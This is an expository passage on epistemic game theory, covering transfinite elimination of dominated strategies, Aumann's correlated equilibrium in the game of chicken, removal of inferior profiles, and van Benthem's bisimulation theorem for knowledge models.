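A limit round therefore applies no test and keeps every strategy that survived all earlier rounds. The process must eventually stop, because every ordinary round that changes anything removes at least one strategy, and there are more ordinals than members of any set of strategies.

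In the corresponding model, the players keep the states that survived every earlier announcement. Apt and Zvesper's one-line proof does not spell out why these form a standard model again, but the check is short. A profile s survives every round before β exactly when sᵢ is in Hᵢ(α) for every player i and every α < β. That is the same as saying that each sᵢ is in Hᵢ(β), so

⋂ (H₁(α) × … × Hₙ(α)) = H₁(β) × … × Hₙ(β),

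where the intersection runs over all α < β. The surviving states are again all the combinations of the surviving strategies. In the standard knowledge model, each player's cells still consist of all the surviving states in which they use the same strategy. Both theorems about announcements therefore continue to hold past ω₀.

The only complication is that the model can be empty at a limit even if every player had strategies left after each earlier round. Apt's *The Many Faces of Rationalizability* (2007) gives a game in which players 1 and 2 have the whole numbers as strategies and lose them one at a time, while player 3, who is indifferent between all outcomes, keeps every strategy. At ω₀ players 1 and 2 have no strategies left, so the model is empty.

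### A strategy that outlasts every finite round

The next game is artificial and serves only as an illustration. Player 1 chooses a, b or one of the numbers 0, 1, 2, …, and player 2 chooses c or one of the same numbers. Let m be a number chosen by player 1 and n a number chosen by player 2. Player 1 receives these payoffs:

| Player 1 | n | c |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1 | 0 |
| **b** | 0 | 1 |
| **m** | 2 if n < m, otherwise 0 | −1 |

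Player 2 receives these:

| Player 2 | n | c |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0 | 1 |
| **b** | 0 | 1 |
| **m** | 2 if m ≤ n, otherwise 0 | 1 |

Suppose both players test for strict dominance. Player 1's strategy 0 never gives more than 0, and a does better against every strategy of player 2, so the first round removes it. Player 2's strategy 0 was worth playing only against player 1's 0, so c now dominates it. Once player 2's 0 is removed, player 1 has no reason to choose 1, and so on.

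| Round | Strategy removed | Player 1 has left | Player 2 has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | player 1's 0 | a, b, 1, 2, … | c, 0, 1, 2, … |
| **2** | player 2's 0 | a, b, 1, 2, … | c, 1, 2, … |
| **3** | player 1's 1 | a, b, 2, 3, … | c, 1, 2, … |
| **4** | player 2's 1 | a, b, 2, 3, … | c, 2, 3, … |
| **…** | | | |
| **ω₀** | none | a, b | c |
| **ω₀ + 1** | a | b | c |

After any finite round, player 2 still has infinitely many numbers, and a does better than b against all of them, so b does not dominate a. No number dominates a either, because a does better against c. So a survives every finite round. At ω₀ only c remains for player 2. Against c, b gives 1 and a gives 0, so the next round removes a. The standard model has infinitely many states after each finite round, two at ω₀ and one at ω₀ + 1.

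Other games with this feature are older. Barton Lipman gave one in 1994 in which the players' beliefs are mixed strategies of the opponent, and Apt describes it as considerably more complex than his own example. In Apt's game, each player chooses an integer from −1 upwards and gives up strategies that are not a best response to any pure strategy of the opponent. The finite rounds remove all the numbers from 0 upwards. Nothing is a best response to −1, because the payoff against it keeps rising with the number chosen, so round ω₀ + 1 removes −1 for both players and leaves no strategies. In the illustration above, the extra round instead leads to (b, c), which is a Nash equilibrium.

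Chen, Long and Luo (2007) showed that global strict dominance can also require infinitely many rounds. Zvesper simplifies one of their examples to obtain games of any length. Suppose both players choose either an ordinal below β or a top strategy. The top strategy always gives 1, and an ordinal gives 1 if the opponent chooses a smaller ordinal and 0 otherwise. The rounds remove 0, then 1, then 2 and so on, and it takes exactly β rounds to leave only the top strategy. (Zvesper also includes β itself as a strategy, which makes the game one round longer than the thesis states.)

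If β is ω₀ + 1, the ordinal ω₀ is removed in the extra round, like a in the illustration. Since ω₀ is a best response to any finite number, the extra round is also necessary if players test for best responses to definite choices. That test would remove a in the first round, because some number does better than a against each n, and b does better than a against c. But a is a best response to a belief that gives c and one remaining number n a probability of one half each. Under this belief, a, b and any number above n each have an expected payoff of one half, and no strategy has a higher one. With probabilistic beliefs, a therefore lasts until the extra round.

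### Why common knowledge needs no extra level

The theorem about common belief places the players' choices inside the final outcome, so they cannot choose a. This holds even though common knowledge consists only of finite levels and a is still in the game at ω₀.

Suppose rationality is common knowledge and player 1 plays a. Player 1 must think that player 2 may play some number n, because b would be better than a if c were the only possibility. For n to be rational, player 2 must think that player 1 may play some m ≤ n. For m to be rational, player 1 must think that player 2 may play a number below m. The numbers keep falling until someone thinks that player 1 may play 0. Playing 0 is never rational, so this contradicts common knowledge of rationality.

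If n is 1,000, the contradiction appears only after about 2,000 levels of knowledge about knowledge. A larger n requires more levels, so no finite number of levels rules out a. All the levels together rule out every number, so P₁(ω) contains no state in which player 2 plays a number. Player 1 therefore knows that player 2 plays c, and a rational player 1 with this knowledge does not choose a. This last inference requires no further level of knowledge, but it does require a separate round in the elimination process.

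This argument relies on the fact that a set contained in each of infinitely many events is also contained in their intersection. Zvesper points out that, as a result, levels of belief beyond ω₀ add nothing in models with possibility correspondences and cannot correspond to separate rounds of elimination. To separate these levels, Zvesper uses topological models, in which players can combine finitely many of their beliefs but not always infinitely many. In these models, a strategy is rational if it passes the test on every event the player believes.

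In the illustration, such a player 1 could believe, for every k, that player 2 will not play a number below k, without concluding that player 2 will play c. Player 1 could then play a even if both players are rational and believe in each other's rationality at every finite level. Only level ω₀ + 1 would exclude a. These models follow the elimination process more closely, but a player who rules out every number and still does not expect c seems less than fully rational.

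### When no strategy is good enough

Suppose a third player picks a number x strictly between 0 and 1 and receives x whatever the others do. The payoffs of players 1 and 2 do not depend on x. Every x is strictly dominated, for instance by (1 + x)/2, so the first round removes all of player 3's strategies and the standard model becomes empty. The second round removes all the strategies of players 1 and 2 as well, because strict dominance is a condition on every joint choice by the opponents, and it holds trivially when no joint choices are left.

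Common knowledge of rationality gives the same result, since player 3 is irrational in every state of every model. Apt accepts empty outcomes as a sign that in some games the players have no rational strategy, and notes that a game may also lack a Nash equilibrium. That conclusion is fair for player 3, though strict, because picking 0.999 counts as irrational even though no other choice could improve on it by as much as 0.001. The conclusion is misleading for players 1 and 2. They have a good solution in (b, c), but no state can represent it because every state must also specify a rational choice for player 3. It makes more sense to analyse their game separately.

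### Why the original game must stay in view

Suppose the players remove only some of the dominated strategies in each round, and player 3 begins by removing every number except ½. Each removed number was strictly dominated when the round began. The local test compares a strategy only with those that remain, so it can no longer eliminate ½. Elimination for the other players continues as before and ends with the single state (b, c, ½). Player 3 could have kept any other number instead, such as 0.2 or 0.9, or none at all, so the local procedure has infinitely many possible outcomes.

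Dufwenberg and Stegeman (2002) used infinite games to show that the result of the usual elimination of strictly dominated strategies can depend on the order of removal. *Nested Removal of Strictly Dominated Strategies in Infinite Games* (Crescenzi, 2025) discusses player 3's problem as a one-player game. Crescenzi proves that the set of possible outcomes stays the same if every removed strategy must be dominated by one that survives the round. Player 3 can therefore end up with only one half without ever removing a number together with all the better ones. For example, player 3 can keep one half and all the numbers above 2/3, then one half and those above 3/4, and so on. Every removed number has a better one that survives the round, but only one half remains at ω₀.

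The global test solves this problem by comparing one half with every number that player 3 originally had. Since ¾ still gives a higher payoff, the test removes one half too. Apt shows that the order of removal never matters for a monotonic test. A slower procedure that removes only some of the failing strategies in each round never removes more than the full one, for the same reason that T_br removes at least as much as local strict dominance. If the slower procedure continues until no remaining strategy fails, T leaves its result unchanged. By Tarski's theorem, that result is then contained in the outcome of the full procedure, so the two outcomes are equal.

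The local test can fail even when every round removes all the dominated strategies. In another of Apt's games, two players each pick an amount greater than 0 and no greater than 100. Each earns the amount they picked, except that both earn 0 if both pick 100. Each amount below 100 is dominated by a slightly larger one, so one round leaves only (100, 100), where the local procedure stops. Either player would do better with any other amount, so the global procedure removes 100 in the next round. Crescenzi also constructs a game in which the local procedure can run in only one order and still stops at strategies that fail the global test.

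Best responses raise the same issue. Apt considers two firms with no costs that set prices greater than 0 and at most 100. The firm with the lower price p sells 100 − p units, and the firms split the profit if they tie. A price of 50 is the best response to any higher price. No price is a best response to 50 or less, because a firm can always earn more by undercutting its rival by a smaller amount. Removing every price that is never a best response therefore leaves only 50 for each firm. The local procedure stops there, with each firm earning 1,250, although either could earn 2,499 by charging 49. If the firms begin by removing only the prices above 50, the next round removes all the remaining prices. The procedure can therefore remove more strategies in total if it removes fewer in the first round, which is hard to defend as an account of rational choice.

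The local and global procedures for strict dominance agree in many infinite games. In a 2026 journal article, Crescenzi proves that they have the same outcomes exactly when, in every restriction where the local procedure can end, any strategy dominated by one of the player's original strategies is also dominated by an original strategy that nothing dominates. This condition holds in all finite games, and in games where the strategy sets are compact and a player's payoff never drops suddenly at the limit of a sequence of their own strategies. If player 3 could also choose 0 and 1, for example, then 1 would dominate every other number and always survive. A 2026 paper by Julien Manili, which Crescenzi cites, gives sufficient conditions for the two procedures to agree under other tests, including rationalizability.

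A standard model does not list the strategies that earlier rounds removed, so a player who looked only at its states could not apply the global test. The player would also need the original game, which supplies the payoffs and the removed strategies. Crescenzi reports that Chen, Long and Luo proved that the profiles compatible with common knowledge of rationality are exactly those that survive global elimination. This is a good reason to prefer the global test when the two tests disagree.

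### Probabilistic beliefs over infinite strategy sets

Type spaces, which describe beliefs by probabilities, make it harder to show that the players can use every surviving strategy. Zoble (2025), in *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations*, studies this problem for two-player games whose strategy sets are Polish spaces, a broad class that includes finite sets, the whole numbers and the real line. Players remove a strategy if no probabilistic belief about the opponent's remaining strategies makes it a best response among all their original strategies, and continue past stage ω₀ if necessary.

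Strategies consistent with rationality and common belief in rationality always survive, and this is straightforward to prove. The converse requires a type that justifies each surviving strategy. Each surviving strategy is a best response to some belief about the opponent's surviving strategies, so we can try to choose one belief for each strategy and build the types from these choices. But a type must assign probabilities to the opponent's types, and if the chosen beliefs vary too irregularly from one strategy to the next, those probabilities may not exist.

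Itai Arieli had already proved the converse for bounded, continuous payoffs. Zoble extends it to bounded payoffs that are Baire class one (pointwise limits of continuous functions), provided that the strategy spaces are also locally compact. Under projective determinacy, an additional axiom of set theory, the converse holds on all Polish spaces for a much larger class of payoffs.

The result does not extend to all bounded payoffs. Zoble shows that if it did, every set of real numbers would be Lebesgue measurable, which contradicts the axiom of choice. Assuming the continuum hypothesis, Zoble constructs a game in which a strategy survives every round but no type makes it compatible with rationality and common belief in rationality. Without the axiom of choice, the general statement is consistent if and only if the existence of an inaccessible cardinal, a very large kind of infinite number,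 is consistent.

Infinite strategy sets cause these difficulties only when beliefs are probabilistic. Possibility correspondences assign no probabilities, so the measurability problem that affects types does not arise. Apt and Zvesper's two-cell standard model therefore includes every surviving profile for strategy sets of any size, as long as elimination continues for as many rounds as the game needs, even infinitely many.

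## Aumann's models and correlated play in the game of chicken

Removing strategies always leaves a rectangular set of profiles, which cannot represent choices that depend on each other. Robert Aumann's models can represent this dependence because they assign probabilities to states and need not include a state for every profile.

### The 1976 model

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, describes two people with a set of states, a partition of the states for each person, and a probability distribution μ over the states. He calls μ a common prior because both people start from it. When the actual state is ω, person i learns only that it lies in the cell Pᵢ(ω), and revises the probability of an event A to

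μ(A ∩ Pᵢ(ω)) / μ(Pᵢ(ω)).

This is the person's posterior for A. Two people with the same prior can have different posteriors because they have different information. But Aumann proves that if their posteriors are common knowledge, they must be equal.

Suppose it is common knowledge that person 1's posterior for A is q₁ and person 2's is q₂. Then both statements are true throughout some evident event F. F consists of whole cells of person 1, and A has probability q₁ within each of them, so A has probability q₁ within F. F also consists of whole cells of person 2, so by the same argument A has probability q₂ within F, and therefore q₁ = q₂.

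Two people's posteriors can differ even if each person knows the other's. Aumann's example has four equally likely states, w₁ to w₄. Person 1's cells are {w₁, w₂} and {w₃, w₄}, person 2's are {w₁, w₂, w₃} and {w₄}, and the event A is {w₁, w₄}. At w₁, person 1's posterior for A is 1/2 and person 2's is 1/3, and each knows the other's. But person 2 thinks that the state may be w₃, where person 1 would not know whether person 2's posterior was 1/3 or 1. The posteriors can differ because they are not common knowledge.

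### Adding the players' strategies

These states need not involve a game. In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, Aumann (1987) applied the model to games with any number of players by letting each state also specify what every player does.

| | Standard model | Aumann 1976 | Aumann 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **States** | exactly the profiles | any set | any finite set |
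| **Strategy functions** | one per player | none | one per player |
| **Information** | none | a partition per person | a partition per player |
| **Probability** | none | a common prior | a common prior |

In both models, a player's strategy function gives the strategy the player chooses in each state. In a standard model these functions are projections, while in Aumann's they can be any functions that are constant on each cell of the player's information partition, so that players know their own strategies. Aumann's state space may also leave out a strategy profile or contain several states with the same profile.

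Aumann wanted to explain why rational players would play an equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium between two players, each has a reason to play their equilibrium strategy only if they expect the other to do the same. Aumann found this reasoning consistent but "hardly compelling". He assumed only that all players maximise their expected payoff given their information, and that this is common knowledge.

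### Chicken with three states

In the game of chicken, two players each choose whether to yield or dare. Aumann uses these payoffs, with player 1's first:

| | Yield | Dare |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Dare** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The best response to yielding is to dare, and the best response to daring is to yield. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria in which one player dares and the other yields. In a third equilibrium, each player independently yields with probability 2/3. Each player's expected payoff is then 4⅔, and the probability that both dare is 1/9.

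Now take a model with three states, each with probability 1/3: (yield, yield), (yield, dare) and (dare, yield). We can imagine a mediator who draws one of these profiles at random and privately tells each player only their own strategy. Player 1's cells are {(yield, yield), (yield, dare)} and {(dare, yield)}, and player 2's are {(yield, yield), (dare, yield)} and {(yield, dare)}.

A player told to yield knows that the other player is equally likely to have received either instruction. Yielding gives an expected payoff of (6 + 2)/2 = 4, and daring gives (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5, so the player obeys. A player told to dare knows that the other player will yield. Daring then gives 7 and yielding gives 6, so this player obeys too.

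Before the draw, each player expects (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5. Switching at random between the Nash equilibria could not give both players this much, because their payoffs add up to 9 in the first two equilibria and 9⅓ in the third, compared with 10 under the correlated draw.

### Aumann's theorem

A probability distribution over profiles is a correlated equilibrium if no player expects to gain by deviating when someone draws a profile from it, tells each player only their own strategy, and the other players follow what they are told. Aumann proves that if the players have a common prior and are all rational at every state, the distribution of profiles is a correlated equilibrium.

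If the players know only their own strategies, the theorem restates the definition. But they may know more. Suppose player 1 yields in several cells. In each one, yielding has at least as high an expected payoff as daring, so it is still at least as good when we average over these cells, weighting each by its probability. A player 1 who knew only that the instruction was to yield would therefore obey. The same argument works for every player and strategy. Since the prior is common, all these averages come from the same distribution over profiles.

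Requiring rationality at every state amounts to assuming common knowledge of rationality. Anything true at every state is common knowledge. Conversely, if rationality is common knowledge at the actual state, we can discard all states outside the smallest evident event that contains that state, and rationality holds at every state that remains.

Conversely, every correlated equilibrium comes from a model of this kind. We can take the profiles with positive probability as the states and let each player know only their own strategy. So giving players more information, which may require several states with the same profile, adds no new distributions of play.

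The conditions for chicken are short enough to write out. A player who dares instead of yielding gains 1 if the other yields and loses 2 if the other dares. Player 1 therefore obeys both instructions exactly when

μ(dare, yield) ≥ 2μ(dare, dare) and 2μ(yield, dare) ≥ μ(yield, yield).

Player 2's conditions are the same with the roles exchanged. Each profile in which exactly one player dares must be at least twice as likely as mutual daring, so mutual daring has a probability of at most one fifth. Similarly, mutual yielding has a probability of at most one half, which limits the two players' average payoff to 5.25. Iterated elimination of strategies gives no such limits, because both strategies are best responses and all four profiles survive.

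Nash equilibrium is a special case of correlated equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, rational players who base their choices on independent private signals play a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium, but they can reach other correlated equilibria if their signals are correlated.

### What a restriction leaves out

Let E be the event that contains the three states. Player 1 yields in some of them and dares in another, and so does player 2. Apt and Zvesper's map from events to restrictions therefore gives

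G_E = ({yield, dare}, {yield, dare}),

which is the whole game. Mutual daring is again possible, although the mediator never recommends it. The restriction also contains no probabilities, so even if all four profiles could occur, it would not record how often each did.

Proper announcements cannot produce the three-state model from the standard model. They can remove (dare, dare) only by removing dare for one player, which would also remove a profile that the mediator uses. However, a standard model can represent the same correlation if we add a prior. We keep all four states, let the players know only their own strategies, and give (dare, dare) probability 0 and the other three 1/3 each. All the expected payoffs above stay the same. A player who dares is then certain that the other will yield, but does not strictly know it, because (dare, dare) is still in that player's cell.

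The two-state model in which announcements failed to match strategy removal also has a natural use in a three-player game of Aumann's. Player 1 chooses top or bottom, player 2 chooses left or right, and player 3 chooses one of three payoff matrices. In the middle matrix, everyone gets 2 at (top, left) and (bottom, right), and 0 elsewhere. In the first matrix, player 3 gets 3 at (top, left) and 0 elsewhere. In the last, player 3 gets 3 at (bottom, right) and 0 elsewhere.

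In one correlated equilibrium, players 1 and 2 choose (top, left) or (bottom, right) with equal probability, and player 3 always chooses the middle matrix. Player 3 gets 2 from the middle matrix and would expect only 1.5 from either of the other matrices. No mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium gives any player more than 1. The correlated equilibrium does better because the profiles (top, right) and (bottom, left) are missing, and a restriction would put them back.

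Such correlation does not require a mediator or a secret agreement. Aumann suggests that players 1 and 2 may have gone to the same business school. Player 3 could then expect them to act alike without knowing what the school teaches.

### Removing profiles instead of strategies

Another way to keep track of such dependence is to remove individual profiles. Robert Stalnaker proposed a procedure of this kind in 1994, and Bonanno later introduced a version that uses only pure strategies. In Bonanno's version, a profile s in a set X is inferior relative to X if some player i has a strategy tᵢ such that

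- tᵢ gives player i a higher payoff than sᵢ against s₋ᵢ, and
- tᵢ gives at least as high a payoff as sᵢ against every combination of the others' strategies that occurs with sᵢ in X.

The procedure removes all inferior profiles simultaneously and repeats until none is left. Chicken has no inferior profiles. At (dare, dare), for example, player 1 would do better by yielding, but yielding does worse than daring against an opponent who yields.

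Trost, in *An Epistemic Characterization of Iterated Deletion of Inferior Strategy Profiles*, gives a game in which the procedure does remove profiles. Player 1 receives these payoffs:

| Player 1 | l | c | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| **u** | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **m** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **d** | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Player 2 receives these:

| Player 2 | l | c | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| **u** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **m** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
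| **d** | 3 | 4 | 2 |

For player 2, c is better than l against u and d, and equally good against m. The first round therefore removes (u, l) and (d, l) but keeps (m, l). Row d now occurs only with c and r, where u is better than d for player 1, so the second round removes (d, c) and (d, r). Column c now occurs only with u and m. Since r is better than c against u and equally good against m, the third round removes (u, c).

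The four remaining profiles, (u, r), (m, l), (m, c) and (m, r), form an L shape rather than a rectangle. The restriction made from their strategies, ({u, m}, {l, c, r}), has six profiles because it brings back (u, l) and (u, c). It therefore omits the fact that player 2 uses l or c only when player 1 plays m.

The result also lies between those of iterated strict dominance, which leaves all nine profiles because no pure strategy strictly dominates another, and iterated weak dominance, which leaves only (u, r). Stalnaker's original procedure allows for mixed strategies and also leaves only (u, r) in this game. If player 1 plays u with probability 0.6 and d with probability 0.4, the expected payoff is at least 2.2 against every column, more than the 2 from m.

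Bonanno answers a question that the removal of strategies left open for weak dominance by removing inferior profiles. Bonanno proves that in finite games where players know their own strategies, the profiles that survive this procedure are exactly those compatible with common knowledge of rationality on the global test for weak dominance. In the earlier game with a weakly dominated strategy, the procedure keeps both (D, L) and (U, L), which agrees with the fixed model in which rationality was common knowledge at (D, L).

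The result concerns knowledge rather than belief because the proof requires the actual state to be among those the player considers possible. Suppose the players know that the profile is in X, and suppose the actual profile is inferior because of player i. Then tᵢ is at least as good as sᵢ in every state that player i considers possible, and strictly better in the actual one, so player i is not rational. This argument would fail if player i had a false belief that excluded the actual state.

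### Can a state include the player's own choice?

Decision theory normally lets people choose any available action after they receive their information. In Aumann's model the state already specifies the action, so player 1 might seem unable to dare at (yield, dare). Aumann replies that the states describe the game from the point of view of an outside observer who does not know what the players will choose. The state includes player 1's choice because player 2 is uncertain about it. Player 1 must take this uncertainty into account and therefore consider states in which player 1 acts differently.

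A harder objection is that players might treat their own choices as evidence about what their opponent will do. In the three-state model of chicken, player 2 yields half the time when player 1 yields, and always when player 1 dares. If player 1 treated daring as evidence that player 2 will yield, daring would have an expected payoff of 7 and yielding only 4, so the strategies would no longer be in equilibrium. In Aumann's calculation, a player told to yield expects only 3.5 from daring, because changing their strategy doesn't change their information about the opponent.

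Aumann defends this by saying that players condition on the information that led them to their choice, not on the choice itself. With a mediator this is surely right, because player 1's message is evidence about player 2's message, and disobeying it does not change what player 2 was told. Without a mediator, something else must supply the information, such as a shared education. A model whose cells separate only a player's own strategies does not specify the source. Aumann's 1974 definition of correlated equilibrium represents a player's information separately from the chosen strategy, which makes his reply easier to understand, and it allows the same distributions of play.

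### Is a common prior justified?

Aumann describes the common prior as the only part of his model that does not follow from the Bayesian approach. In Leonard Savage's theory, which he adopts, each person has their own utilities and their own probabilities. It is not obvious why people's probabilities must agree when their utilities can differ.

Aumann answers that nobody can have unbiased tastes, but people do try to make unbiased estimates of probability. They ask experts for such estimates and criticise each other for wishful thinking. He also follows John Harsanyi, who argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities.

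The 1976 theorem seems to be evidence against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions often disagree openly about probabilities. Aumann acknowledges this, but replies that even such people may suspect each other of systematic errors, like the biases that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had documented. Open disagreement could also result from the failure of an assumption that the proof uses but the theorem does not state. Lederman (2015), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identifies four such assumptions, including that the people have common knowledge of which prior they share.

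These replies show that disagreement does not refute the common prior, but they give little reason to expect strangers who play a game once to share a prior. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls the assumption "controversial" and notes that Aumann's claim about correlated equilibrium depends on it.

Without a common prior, the players still play what Aumann calls a subjective correlated equilibrium, in which each calculates expected payoffs from their own prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge* likewise states that rationality gives a correlated equilibrium and the common prior makes it "objective".

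In chicken, suppose player 1's prior assigns probability 0.99 to (dare, yield) and 0.01 to (yield, dare), while player 2's prior reverses them. In the standard knowledge model, both players are rational at all four states, including (dare, dare), where each is certain that the other will yield. So the limit of one in five on mutual daring no longer applies, and they could both dare every time.

Aumann himself considers subjective correlated equilibrium too weak to be useful. He illustrates this with a game in which player 2 loses whatever player 1 wins. Player 1 receives these payoffs:

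| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Centre** | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| **Bottom** | −2 | −9 | 9 |

Top guarantees player 1 at least 1, and left guarantees that player 2 loses no more than 1, so one would expect rational players to choose (top, left). With a common prior, this is the only correlated equilibrium. But suppose the players use only the other two rows and columns, and each thinks that their own favourable outcomes have a total probability of 2/3, whichever of these strategies they use. Each then expects 9 × 2/3 − 9 × 1/3 = 3, although their actual payoffs always sum to zero. Neither wants to switch to top or left, which would give only 2.

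Aumann takes examples like this as a reason to keep the common prior. One could equally conclude that rationality alone implies less than he hoped. In *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, Brandenburger and Dekel (1987) assume common knowledge of rationality without a common prior. They derive correlated rationalizability and show that it is equivalent to a refinement of subjective correlated equilibrium. In finite games, the correlated rationalizable strategies are those that survive iterated removal of strategies strictly dominated by a pure or mixed strategy. The result is therefore again a restriction on strategies, which a standard model can represent without probabilities. The limits on how often the players of chicken both dare or both yield come from the common prior.

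## A coordination game that needs more states than strategy profiles

In correlated equilibrium, several states with the same profile add no new patterns of play. Such states matter when we ask what players know about each other's knowledge, which game theorists call higher-order knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a coordination game between Ann, who chooses a row, and Bob, who chooses a column:

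| | l | r |
|---|---|---|
| **u** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **d** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Every strategy is a best response to one of the opponent's strategies, so elimination removes none of them. Ann's best choice depends on what she expects Bob to do, which depends on what she thinks he expects her to do.

### What Ann knows about Bob's knowledge

Let E be the event that Ann plays u, and let K_B E be the event that Bob knows E. In all four states of the standard knowledge model, Bob considers both of Ann's strategies possible, so K_B E is empty. Ann therefore knows in every state that Bob doesn't know E, Bob knows that she knows this, and so on. The same argument works for every other strategy, so it is common knowledge that neither player knows the other's choice.

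It makes sense that Bob does not know Ann's choice, because he has not seen it yet. But Ann need not be certain that he doesn't know it. She may suspect that he knows her habits or has overheard her plans, and the payoffs do not rule this out.

The encyclopedia represents Ann's suspicion by adding a fifth state w′, in which Bob knows that Ann plays u. The players use the same strategies at w′ as at w₁.

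| State | Profile | Ann considers possible | Bob considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **w′** | (u, l) | w′, w₁, w₃ | w′ |
| **w₁** | (u, l) | w′, w₁, w₃ | w₁, w₂ |
| **w₂** | (d, l) | w₂, w₄ | w₁, w₂ |
| **w₃** | (u, r) | w′, w₁, w₃ | w₃, w₄ |
| **w₄** | (d, r) | w₂, w₄ | w₃, w₄ |

E now contains w′, w₁ and w₃, and K_B E contains only w′. When Ann plays u, she considers w′ possible, so she no longer knows that Bob doesn't know E. When she plays d, she still knows it, because E is false and nobody can know something false. The event "Ann knows that Bob does not know E" has therefore shrunk from all the states to {w₂, w₄}. At w₁, both players use the same strategies and consider the same profiles possible as before, and only what Ann knows about Bob's knowledge has changed.

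### Are four states really too few?

This change requires the additional state described in the encyclopedia only if the players' information at the original four states stays the same. We can instead keep four states and let Bob know the whole profile whenever he plays r. At (u, l) he still doesn't know that Ann plays u, but Ann considers (u, r) possible, where he would know it. This is still a standard model, but no longer the standard knowledge model.

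But Ann's suspicion is now rather strange, because she suspects Bob of knowing that she is playing u only when he plays r. That would be irrational, since he would get 0 from r and 3 from l. If we also want Ann to know that Bob is rational, four states are too few. She knows her own strategy, so at (u, l) the only other state she can consider possible is (u, r). Bob doesn't know E at (u, l), so for Ann to suspect that he does, he would have to know it at (u, r), where playing r would then be irrational.

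The five-state model avoids this problem. In every state, each player's strategy is a best response to something they consider possible, so it is common knowledge that both players are rational.

With one state per profile, what each player knows can depend only on the profile. The model therefore cannot represent Ann being unsure whether Bob is playing l because he knows her choice or only because he hopes she will play u. Changing the possibility correspondences does not help, since Bob would still have only one set of possibilities at (u, l). This is the strongest reason not to treat standard models as the general setting for studying knowledge in games.

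The same limitation applies to rationality when beliefs are probabilistic. The encyclopedia also has a six-state model of this game in which two states have the profile (u, r). In one, Bob gives u and d equal probability, so his expected payoff is 1.5 from l and 0.5 from r, and playing r is irrational. In the other, he is wrongly certain that Ann plays d, so playing r is rational. With a single state for (u, r), the profile would determine whether he was rational.

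Adding w′ removes only one assumption. At w₁, for example, Bob still knows that Ann does not know that he plays l. For him to suspect that she does know, with everything else unchanged, the model needs another state.

### Van Benthem's equivalence theorem

Van Benthem has a reply to this kind of objection. Although his general game models can only omit profiles and never repeat them, he states a theorem, for which he refers to his 1996 book, that every partition model of knowledge is equivalent to a general game model. Here "equivalent" means that there is a bisimulation between the two models, a relation that pairs states of one model with states of the other. If it pairs m with n, three conditions must hold:

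- The same basic facts are true at m and n.
- If a player considers m′ possible at m, then at n the player considers possible some state n′ that is paired with m′.
- The second condition also holds with the two models exchanged.

Paired states agree on every statement about the basic facts, what the players know and what is common knowledge. Suppose Ann knows p at m, and let n′ be any state she considers possible at n. By the third condition, n′ is paired with some state she considers possible at m. Since p is true at that state, and paired states agree on p, p is also true at n′. So Ann also knows p at n.

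To turn the five-state model into a general game model, we can label each state with the cells that contain it. Lomuscio, van der Meyden and Ryan (2018), in *Knowledge in Multi-Agent Systems*, use this method for systems of communicating agents. Ann has one cell for u and one for d. Bob has one cell for r but two for l, because he can tell w′ apart from w₁ and w₂. If l* stands for the cell that contains only w′, the labels are as follows:

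| | l* | l | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| **u** | w′ | w₁ | w₃ |
| **d** | no state | w₂ | w₄ |

Each state has a different label, and each player knows only their own part of the label. The five states are therefore the full model of a two-by-three game with one profile removed. The profile (d, l*) is missing because Bob cannot know that Ann plays u when she actually plays d.

This method works whenever the players know their own strategies and the basic facts concern only strategies. If two states lie in the same cell for every player, they have the same profile and every player considers the same states possible in both. We can therefore merge them without changing what the players know, and each remaining state then has its own label.

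If there are other basic facts, the labels may not be enough. Suppose that it is either raining or dry, and neither player knows which. Both states lie in the same cell for both players, so they have the same label but cannot be merged. Lomuscio and colleagues handle such cases by making copies of the states. Here two copies of each are enough:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | rain | dry |
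| **Row 2** | dry | rain |

Ann knows the row and Bob knows the column. Every row and every column contains a state where it is raining and a state where it is not, so neither player knows whether it is raining. This is common knowledge, as before. Pairing each copied state with its original gives a bisimulation.

But in the model with the copies, Ann and Bob would know the weather if they pooled their information, whereas in the original model they would not. Logicians call what a group would know by pooling its information "distributed knowledge", and van Benthem notes that bisimulation does not preserve it.

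### The theorem changes the game

Without the third action that the construction gave Bob, no general game model could be equivalent to the five-state model. A general game model of the original game has at most one state where Ann plays u and Bob plays l, so a bisimulation would have to pair both w′ and w₁ with that state. This is impossible, because Bob knows E at w′ but not at w₁.

Bob can choose l over r, but he can't choose the new action l* over l, because he can't decide to know what Ann is doing. If we treated l* as a strategy, Bob could announce that he was playing it, and the announcement would remove every state in which Ann plays d. This is the same kind of mismatch as in Apt and Zvesper's two-state model.

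Even with more actions, a full model would not be enough. In the standard knowledge model of any two-player game, if Ann considers it possible that Bob knows p, then Bob knows that Ann considers p possible. Suppose Ann considers it possible that Bob plays b and knows p. Then p is true in every state in column b. Whatever row Ann chooses, she considers column b possible, so she considers p possible in every state, and Bob therefore knows that she does.

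This rule fails at w₁. Ann considers w′ possible, where Bob knows that she plays u, but Bob considers w₂ possible, where Ann knows that she plays d. The five-state model is therefore not equivalent to any standard knowledge model, however many strategies we add. Lomuscio and colleagues credit the rule to Catach (1988) and prove that adding it to the usual laws of knowledge gives all the laws for two agents in models where every combination of the agents' information occurs.

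The missing profile matters because, as van Benthem and colleagues explain, a full matrix makes the players' actions independent. In the five-state model, Bob's information depends on Ann's action, which is necessary for him to know what she is doing.

Van Benthem's theorem shows that general game models obey the same laws of knowledge as partition models in general. But it gives much less support for using strategy profiles as states, because the profiles may belong to a different game from the original.

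### Type spaces

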